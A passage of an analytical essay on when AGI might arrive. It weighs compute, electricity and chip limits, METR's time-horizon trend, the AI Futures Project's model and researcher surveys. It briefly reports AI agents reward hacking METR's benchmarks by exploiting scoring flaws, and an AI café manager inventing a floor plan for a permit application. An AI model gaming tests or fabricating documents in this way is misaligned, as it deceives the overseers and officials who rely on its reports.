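Investors have so far been willing to pay. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin estimated the industry's capital spending on AI at perhaps $600 billion for 2026, spread across many data centres. He estimated that the data centres would have to bring in about the same amount every year to earn a good return. In July he expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach over $200 billion in annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) by the end of the year. That is far short of $600 billion,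 but revenue has been growing faster than computing power. If that continues, lack of money may not be what stops growth in computing power around 2030.

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. Because returns are uncertain, investors would also expand in smaller steps and check the results before committing more. With these delays, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

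Longer lead times for larger projects can slow growth in computing power even if nobody cuts a budget. Suppose companies start projects at a pace that would increase computing power fourfold a year, so that every 1.7 years they start one ten times larger. If a project ten times larger takes a year longer to finish, the finished projects grow tenfold only every 2.7 years, or about 2.4-fold a year.

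Electricity is a less definite limit. Todd estimated in 2025 that AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if sales held steady, and that ten times as many chips would use at least 40%. He thought the country could supply that much, but only by building many power plants. A company with a trillion dollars in yearly revenue might be able to pay for a training system drawing 30–50 gigawatts, which is 6–10% of average American electricity use. The supply chains for such a system would probably take until the mid-2030s to build.

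Chip production has the clearest timetable. AI companies have expanded quickly partly by taking manufacturing capacity from phones, games and ordinary computers. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year, and he expects AI to absorb a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030. Suppose that AI uses 10% of advanced capacity today, that production of AI chips doubles every year, as Todd estimates it roughly has, and that total capacity grows by 20% a year. AI's share then rises by a factor of 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 each year and reaches 100% after four and a half years. After that, production of AI chips can grow by only 20% a year unless the industry builds factories faster.

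A war over Taiwan could cut the supply of AI chips much sooner, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones. Todd thought such a conflict might delay AGI by several years, into the early 2030s. A disruption could therefore make AGI in 2032–2036 either more or less likely.

Data seems less of a limit now than it once did. Todd thought there would be enough text for the training runs of 2028, and that companies had in any case found a way around a shortage by using *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The correct solutions then become data for the next model.

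*Slowdown After 2028* is less optimistic. It projects that natural text will run out around 2029 and cites signs that this kind of training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. If no commercial breakthrough arrives by then, training compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Growth that had been fourfold a year would fall to about 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Matching the progress made in the roughly six years after ChatGPT came out would then take another 20 to 25 years.

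Checkable answers are also scarce outside mathematics and coding. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by letting them run real businesses, had an AI system manage a café in Stockholm. The system hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it invented a floor plan for a permit application, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many human owners would also have lost money on a new café, so this is weak evidence about AGI. But running a café is an example of work for which nobody can easily generate training data by checking answers.

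Todd also expected a shortage of researchers. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so constant progress requires a growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, doubling roughly every 14 months. Todd expected this kind of growth to slow in the early 2030s, but the supply of scientists alone does not require it to. He estimated that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI and that the world has about 10 million scientists. That leaves room for ten doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling every two years. A shortage by 2030 would therefore have to be a shortage of people with the right ability, or of computing power for their experiments.

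### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow earlier because he thinks additional computing power will bring smaller improvements. He told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error in a model's predictions takes a million times as much computation. If error falls as a power of computation, the exponent is about 0.05, and ten times as much computation removes only about 11% of the remaining error. Another halving would take ten years if computation grew fourfold each year, and 34 years if it grew 1.5-fold.

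This may be less bad for AI progress than it sounds. By the same rule, the 300,000-fold increase in computation from GPT-2 to GPT-4, counting gains in algorithms as extra computation, reduced the error by slightly less than half. That was enough to turn a program that could hardly write a page into one that passed college entrance exams. Nobody knows whether another halving would be as useful, so the rule alone doesn't show that capabilities will improve more slowly.

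In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He saw room to increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as the earlier stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Companies could also keep raising benchmark scores by spending more each time a model answers. He thought scaling might matter about half as much in future as it had, but acknowledged that researchers might find something new to scale.

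Some later evidence counts against Ord. In January 2026, Wiblin argued that more than half of the previous year's gains might have come from letting models use more computation per question. By July he had partly withdrawn this, because a Redwood Research analysis found that AI still completed tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks got longer. This finding weakens the claim that rising costs per answer will soon stop progress, but it comes from a single benchmark, and Ord's main prediction concerns years that had not yet begun.

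### What could keep the hazard up

Algorithms could keep improving even if spending levels off. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* combines the threefold yearly gain from algorithms with a 1.4-fold gain from better hardware. Effective compute would then grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, if AI investment stayed a constant share of the economy. Under the logarithmic assumption used above, that growth corresponds to a hazard of about 7% instead of 4%. If the hazard drops to 7% in 2031, about 17% of the probability falls in 2032–2036.

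However, this treats progress in algorithms as independent of computing power. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the numbers of researchers and experiments have both grown every year. If both grow more slowly, the threefold gain probably shrinks as well. For this example, 4% to 7% therefore seems more defensible than 12% or nearly zero.

AI could also do the research itself. Todd writes that progress would feed on itself if doubling the research effort at least doubled the quality of algorithms with the same number of chips. Each improvement would then let companies run enough additional AI researchers to produce the next one, until some other limit stopped them. The condition depends on r, the number of doublings in quality from one doubling of effort. If r is 0.7, the first doubling in quality leads to another 0.7 of a doubling, then 0.49, and so on, for a total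 of 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 doublings before the process fades. If r is above 1, each step is larger than the one before. Todd reports that, based on estimates from past research, there is a good chance that r is above 1, but it could also be below.

Even if r is high, a shortage of chips could hold automated researchers back. Wiblin notes that if a company replaced its entire research staff with AI, progress might only double in speed, because experiments would still need computing power. Progress could also speed up tenfold or twentyfold. It is therefore uncertain whether automated research would make up for a shortage of computing power.

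The timing of automation matters as much as its strength. The trend in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) implies that in about four years AI could reliably complete month-long tasks, at which point automation might substantially speed up AI research. Growth in computing power would probably begin to slow near the end of the same period. If automation comes before the slowdown, the hazard may never dip, but if it comes a few years later, transformative AI could become more likely to arrive in 2032–2036. For example, with an annual hazard of 12% until 2030, 4% in 2031–2033 and 20% from 2034, the probability of arrival in 2032–2036 is about 30%, higher than with a constant 12%.

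The AI Futures Project's model assumes that computing power and human labour will grow more slowly in later years. This stretches the forecast towards distant dates, so if a year passes without an automated coder, the group could become less certain of when one will arrive.

### The case for transformative AI by 2035

*Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a 140-page Convergence Analysis report on how transformative AI could arrive by 2035, makes the longest argument that a slowdown would not rule out early dates. It sets out seven scenarios. In one, companies keep scaling up computing power without serious obstacles, and this alone produces transformative AI. Three others begin with a serious bottleneck. In one of these, revenue from AI pays for a way past it. In the other two, AI systems take over enough research either to keep progress going at its current speed or to accelerate it. A fifth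 scenario combines continued scaling with automated research. The last two depend on a new approach to building AI.

The strongest part of the case concerns automated research, which would have to improve AI fast enough, for long enough and from an early enough start to make it transformative by 2035. According to the report, it is hard to argue that AI could begin improving itself within a few years and still not become transformative by 2035, since even steady progress might be enough. Sceptics have a stronger argument if they claim that self-improvement will start late or that AI still has very far to go. Convergence Analysis mostly leaves open when self-improvement will start and how much progress is still needed, and the answers largely determine whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2050.

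The report also treats the number of plausible scenarios as evidence for early dates. This works only if each scenario adds probability not already covered by the others. Seven mutually exclusive scenarios with a 3% chance each add up to 21%, but dividing one scenario into seven versions doesn't raise the total. The report gives no scenario a probability, so it supports the claim that transformative AI by 2035 is plausible but doesn't show how likely it is. "By 2035" also includes the years before 2032.

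### What a slowdown would look like

The most direct sign of a slowdown would be the world's available computing power less than doubling for two years in a row. Wiblin says it has been tripling every year, and the irregular opening of large data centres would not easily explain two years of such slow growth. Companies would probably also postpone or shrink their largest planned clusters, and AI's share of advanced chip and memory production would stop rising.

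The price of renting older chips could help identify the cause of a slowdown. The rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, which suggests demand was growing faster than supply. If growth in computing power slowed while such prices stayed high, the likely cause would be a shortage of chips or electricity. Falling prices and cancelled projects would suggest that customers were no longer willing to pay for more AI, and would make a quick recovery less likely.

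Progress in AI capabilities could slow even if growth in computing power did not. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks, and according to Wiblin it has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. A clear fall in that rate from 2027 onwards would support Ord's view. Companies can raise scores by spending more or by training on what the benchmarks measure, so a steady rise would count against his view only if the cost per task stayed about the same and AI also improved at work without easily checked answers. A deliberate pause by the leading companies would also flatten the index, but the hazard could recover as soon as they resumed training.

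## Dates extrapolated from the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasts based on computing power depend on an estimate of how much AGI would require, which nobody has been able to check. Another way to get a date is to measure what AI systems can already do and extend the trend. Forecasters most often use the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in March 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called the trend in time horizons flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

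### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to finish it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.

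AI agents (language models with tools for running code and editing files) then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each agent gets six independent runs at every task. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve amounts to

odds of success = (h / t)^k,

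where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These give k ≈ 0.58, so doubling a task's length cut the odds of success by about a third.

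A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours. When AI agents succeed at such tasks, they usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

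METR found in 2025 that a task's length strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it, so length works as a measure of difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this is because agents have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step.

The last stage is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the 50% horizons of some well-known models:

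| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI can do had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time works out to about six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

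In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates and warned that the test's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published a new version of the test, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. This account of the new results is second-hand, but the doubling time is close to earlier estimates.

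### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster has to choose a threshold. One candidate is a work-year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3.

At four months each, these doublings take a little over three years and end in mid-2029. A lower threshold of one work-month, about 167 hours, needs only 5.7 doublings.

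| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | early 2028 | March 2029 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |
| 12 months | February 2032 | September 2035 |

The starting value matters less than the doubling time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which would make the dates in the four-month row about six weeks earlier.

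For AI to first complete work-year-long tasks in 2032–2036, the length of tasks it can do would have to double every 7 to 14 months on average from May 2026. For work-month-long tasks, the range is 12 to 22 months. Even METR's original trend of doubling every seven months, which most forecasters now consider too slow, reaches a work-year shortly before 2032.

Slower growth in computing power could produce such averages, but only if the slowdown came soon. If horizons double every four months until the end of 2027 and every 12 months after that, they reach a work-year in mid-2032. If the slowdown starts one year later, they reach it in mid-2030, because most of the doublings happen before the slowdown.

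Using the 50% horizon instead of the 80% horizon gives a date most of a year earlier, around the middle of 2028. The 50% horizon was one work week in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, and it would take 5.6 doublings of 3.6 months each to reach a work-year.

None of these dates is yet a forecast of AGI or transformative AI. A work-year is a round number, and nobody has shown that an AI with that horizon could be transformative. The tasks are also nearly all software tasks.

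### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a model in December 2025 that tries to bridge the gap between METR's trend and AGI. It first forecasts the automated coder, the milestone at which a company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI. The main inputs for that step are:

- how fast the time horizon is doubling now,
- what horizon an automated coder would need,
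- whether later doublings will be quicker or slower than present ones,
- how fast computing power and the human research workforce will grow.

The model converts the required horizon into a required amount of effective compute, then simulates how long AI companies will take to reach it. Forecasters enter ranges instead of single numbers, so the result is a distribution of dates. This avoids the fault that Hobbhahn found in Cotra's report.

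Even with an automated coder, people would still have to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls *research taste*. In the second part of the model, AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI does more of the research that produces further growth. This leads to a *superhuman AI researcher*. The model reaches this stage when a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. AGI, by the group's demanding definition, comes next, followed by superintelligence.

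The time between milestones depends on the same feedback as in Davidson's 2023 model. A shortage of chips or new ideas could lengthen the gap between the automated coder and superintelligence from months to years.

With the December version of the model, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032, just inside the window. The gap of more than two years came from their different judgements about the inputs.

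In April 2026 both moved their forecasts earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. Newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one.

Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Shortening each of the other nine or so doublings by a month and a half saves another 14 months. The total is about 20 months, close to the year and a half that Kokotajlo's median moved. The faster doubling time comes from measurement, but the lower requirement, which accounts for almost a third of the total, was one person's reaction to using a new model.

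### What the year 2034 referred to

Press reports on the December version said that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast to 2034. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still presented this as Kokotajlo's current view on 12 October 2026, six months after the April revision.

The article gives 2034 first as Kokotajlo's median for AGI and then as the date for superintelligence, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s. But in January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030, and he forecast an automated coder for late 2029. The article's date for autonomous coding does match Lifland's forecast. Its starting point, 2027, is the old scenario's most likely year, not Kokotajlo's median.

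The best-known forecast for the middle of the window was never Kokotajlo's date for AGI, and by April the group had replaced the version it came from. That update moved the group's median dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's in mid-2029.

Romeo Dean, a member of the group and co-author of *AI 2027*, did write a scenario set in the window. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, published in late 2025, has AI begin to improve very rapidly in 2032. A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, so its date is weaker evidence than a median from a model. Dean also co-wrote the group's November 2026 update, whose authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

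### The move to 2027

In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Suppose that AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and that the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months. Engineers would be ten times as fast, an excess of 9, after log₂(9/0.5) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 25 months. This method has the advantage of concerning real work, but companies mostly estimate the uplift by asking their staff.

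The larger revision came in November, after METR published a report on Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result, that scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would make the pace 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the historical one.

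Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had not expected this. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. In August he had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now the whole group thought it likely in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

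Several of their methods gave dates in 2027. Extending Anthropic's recent pace linearly gave July or September of that year. Extending the company's own figures for how much of its research AI carries out gave late 2027, and self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, three months after they published. The median moved later when they also required that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

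This agreement is weaker than it looks, because most of the methods depend on data from one company in one year. Filtering the model also leaves only runs that its developers considered very unlikely in August, so if METR's estimate is too high, the filter selects the wrong runs.

METR's estimate is quite uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since. But the index could understate what happens once AI automates more of the research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth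 in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, told readers the debate needed far more and far better concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the group had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, so his disagreement gives little support to dates in the 2030s.

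The project's record also suggests some caution about 2027. By its own grading, measurable progress up to July 2026 had run at about three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*.

### Few long tasks, and runs that cheat

METR's estimates were least certain for the most capable models, which forecasters most needed to measure. The confidence interval for the length of tasks Opus 4.6 could do ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and few remained to show where it failed. David Rein, who helped design the method, said that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

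Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks are also the ones for which METR most often has to guess the human time. She still took the result seriously. In January she had predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. If Astra's work week is right, the year is ending near the top of her range.

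The range of 5 to 66 hours spans about 3.7 doublings, which take only 15 months at the current rate. An error of that size would matter a great deal in choosing between 2027 and 2028, but it wouldn't move a forecast from 2029 to the middle of the 2032–2036 window.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR says that they were skilled professionals, and that its timings are probably too long for someone who already knows the project. If every timing were twice as long as it should be, the corrected horizons would be half as long and each date would move one doubling time later. The trend itself would change only if the error grew with the length of the task.

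Some AI agents also get credit without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such *reward hacking* with keywords and language models, and several people review the suspicious runs before deciding how to score them. Their decision can greatly change an agent's horizon. If an agent succeeds at half of all five-hour tasks and reviewers disallow a fifth of those successes, its success rate falls to 40%. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, that cuts its horizon in half.

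That is again one doubling, or about four months. But if newer models cheat more often and reviewers miss it, part of the apparent trend would come from the increase in cheating.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. If the curve for Opus 4.5 held at high success rates, the model's 95% horizon would have been about two minutes and its 99% horizon about seven seconds. METR replies that it would need many more short tasks to measure such values, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are alike. That seems reasonable for the benchmark, where the delay from requiring 80% success instead of 50% is roughly constant.

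### The shape of the curve

All of the dates in the table assume that the doubling time stays the same. The forecast behind *AI 2027* also allowed for a *superexponential* trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the total time for n doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

From 3.1 hours, a work-year then takes 25 months instead of 37 and arrives in mid-2028. After 40 months the horizon is infinite.

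In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of that forecast, and this curve was one of its main targets. If a trend must become infinite on a fixed date, the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. Under the formula above, an AI that could only do one-second tasks would reach tasks that take a work-year in 36 months. An AI that starts at 3.1 hours, a horizon more than 11,000 times longer, would get there only 11 months sooner. With constant four-month doublings, the gap would be four and a half years.

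One reason to expect the trend to steepen is that people can carry on a project for years, because they can divide it up, notice mistakes and return to earlier steps. An AI with the same skills would not start to fail more often than people at any particular task length, so its horizon on this scale would have no limit. If so, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially on the way to AGI. This doesn't show that the faster growth has begun, or that each doubling should be 10% quicker than the last.

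METR compared several curves with the data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite on a fixed date. Horizons have doubled faster since then. This could be evidence of superexponential growth, but a single change from a slower rate to a faster one would look much the same so far. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing, but it acknowledges that the early part of such a curve is almost identical to an exponential. The fit therefore can't rule out a plateau in the 2030s.

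The AI Futures Project has accepted part of the criticism. It calls disagreement about the curve one of two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, and it turned to uplift partly for this reason.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, has since questioned this scale by refitting results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

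That finding mainly weakens the early part of the trend. The models released between GPT-4 and o1 crossed the easy stretch. Models released since o1 have been on the harder stretch, yet their horizons have doubled even faster. On this scale, the acceleration since 2024 is therefore larger than it appears on METR's chart.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

The criticism most relevant to 2032–2036 is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. A program can score them, they don't involve other people, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR has said so since its first paper, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

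OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports AI's estimated success rate on real research tasks inside the company. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

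Naam uses such data to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. From the models' benchmark scores, one would expect horizons of 5 to 10 hours, which is 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He also finds that the gap is growing.

A constant gap would only cause a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. A horizon of 16 minutes on real work in October 2026 would then reach a work-year in early 2031 instead of mid-2029. It would reach a work-year between 2032 and 2036 if it doubled every 5 to 9½ months, which is not much slower than the benchmark trend.

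Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate. METR's kind of curve, drawn through OpenAI's two pairs of figures, gives roughly these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Extending the trends to tasks that take a work-year gives late 2030 for the first row and about 2046 for the second. Two points per curve are far too few for a forecast, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But the calculation shows how Naam can see slow progress in the same figures that OpenAI presents as rapid progress. OpenAI's agents improved a lot at long tasks they used to fail, but their reliability on short tasks improved much less.

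Part of that may have nothing to do with AI. If more than a fifth of real requests are too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach an 80% success rate on tasks of any length. Naam tries to correct for this, and his conclusion depends on whether he has corrected enough.

In its November update, METR more directly tested work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to train models for such work using checkable answers, since it may take months to find out whether a research question was a good choice.

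These results are weaker evidence against an early automated coder than against an early superhuman AI researcher. Programs can test much of a coder's work, but in research, people would still have to decide what to investigate. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its coding, the automated coder could arrive before 2030 and the superhuman AI researcher several years later, between 2032 and 2036.

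## Dates from surveys, forecasting platforms and named individuals

Most people who have put a date on AGI did so without a model, by filling in a survey, entering a number on a forecasting website or answering an interviewer's question. The dates they have given since 2023 range from late 2026 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from how the organisers worded the question and whom they asked.

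### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It emails people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Some of them estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI), and others when machines will be able to do every occupation (full automation of labour). The combined answers reached even odds in these years:

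| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the first three rows are from Grace and colleagues, though AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* originally gave 2059 as the HLMI date from that year's survey. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a 2012–13 survey in which the median date for machines that could do most professions about as well as a typical person was 2040–2050.

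AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six venues, and 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%. It then removed those it had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in the month when OpenAI released o1, whose time horizon was about 40 minutes, so their 2042 forecast predates most of the progress that led other forecasters to revise their dates in 2026.

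Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement. Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2036 at 60%, 10% and 2%. The mean is 24%, but the median is 10%. The mean reflects the views of a confident minority more than the median does, and the choice between them matters most for early dates, where a few people account for much of the probability.

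The spread of the 2023 forecast, which reached 10% after four years and 50% after 24, allows a rough estimate of the 2024 forecast's probability for 2032–2036. If the 2024 forecast, with its median of 18 years, is roughly lognormal and has the same relative spread, about 25% of its probability falls before 2032, 14% in 2032–2036 and 61% later.

### Why one event gets two dates

In all four surveys, researchers expected full automation of labour more than half a century after HLMI. Yet an occupation is a collection of tasks, so full automation should be possible as soon as HLMI is, or sooner.

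The most likely explanation is a *framing effect*, in which the way a question is posed changes people's answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 people the HLMI question and 774 the labour question. It assigned topics at random, so the second group is unlikely to have been much more sceptical than the first.

Before dating the automation of all occupations, the labour group estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it, so they had just considered a difficult example when they reached the final question. The HLMI group had no such exercise before its question about "every task". AI Impacts also told only the HLMI group to assume no major disruption to science.

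Grace and colleagues don't settle what causes the gap, but the order of the questions seems to explain more of it than the instruction does. A war or economic collapse could delay automation, but respondents would have to consider one very likely for it to add half a century to the median.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asked what respondents could be imagining if they meant both dates literally. They would have to imagine AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, but still cannot do some jobs for generations. Probably nobody imagines this, because most respondents never had to reconcile the two answers.

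A smaller change of wording also moves the date. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. It asked the other half for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the group given fixed periods put a 50% chance 34 years away, in about 2057, while the group asked for years put it 17 years away, in about 2040. If the same two-to-one ratio held in 2024, the combined date of 2042 would combine one answer near 2037 with another near 2050, about one and fourteen years after the 2032–2036 window.

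A third, indirect estimate comes from surveys asking researchers how far their own area had advanced towards human-level performance since they began working in it. In 2023, extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation of labour. This gives some reason to prefer the HLMI date, although the researchers were guessing what fraction of the distance their area had covered.

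The 2022 and 2023 surveys also give reason to doubt how carefully respondents revise the HLMI date. It moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, while the dates for the 32 specific tasks in both, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the task dates were within a decade, so they had less room to move, but the time remaining until HLMI also shrank by more than a third, a much larger proportion than for a typical task. After ChatGPT, researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their expectations of what it would do next.

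AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that its headline date was biased because it left out the labour question. The surveys are good evidence that published researchers now expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2016, but poor evidence for any particular year.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month, which makes changes of opinion easier to follow. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. A separate group is made up of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts' conditional median for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it did.

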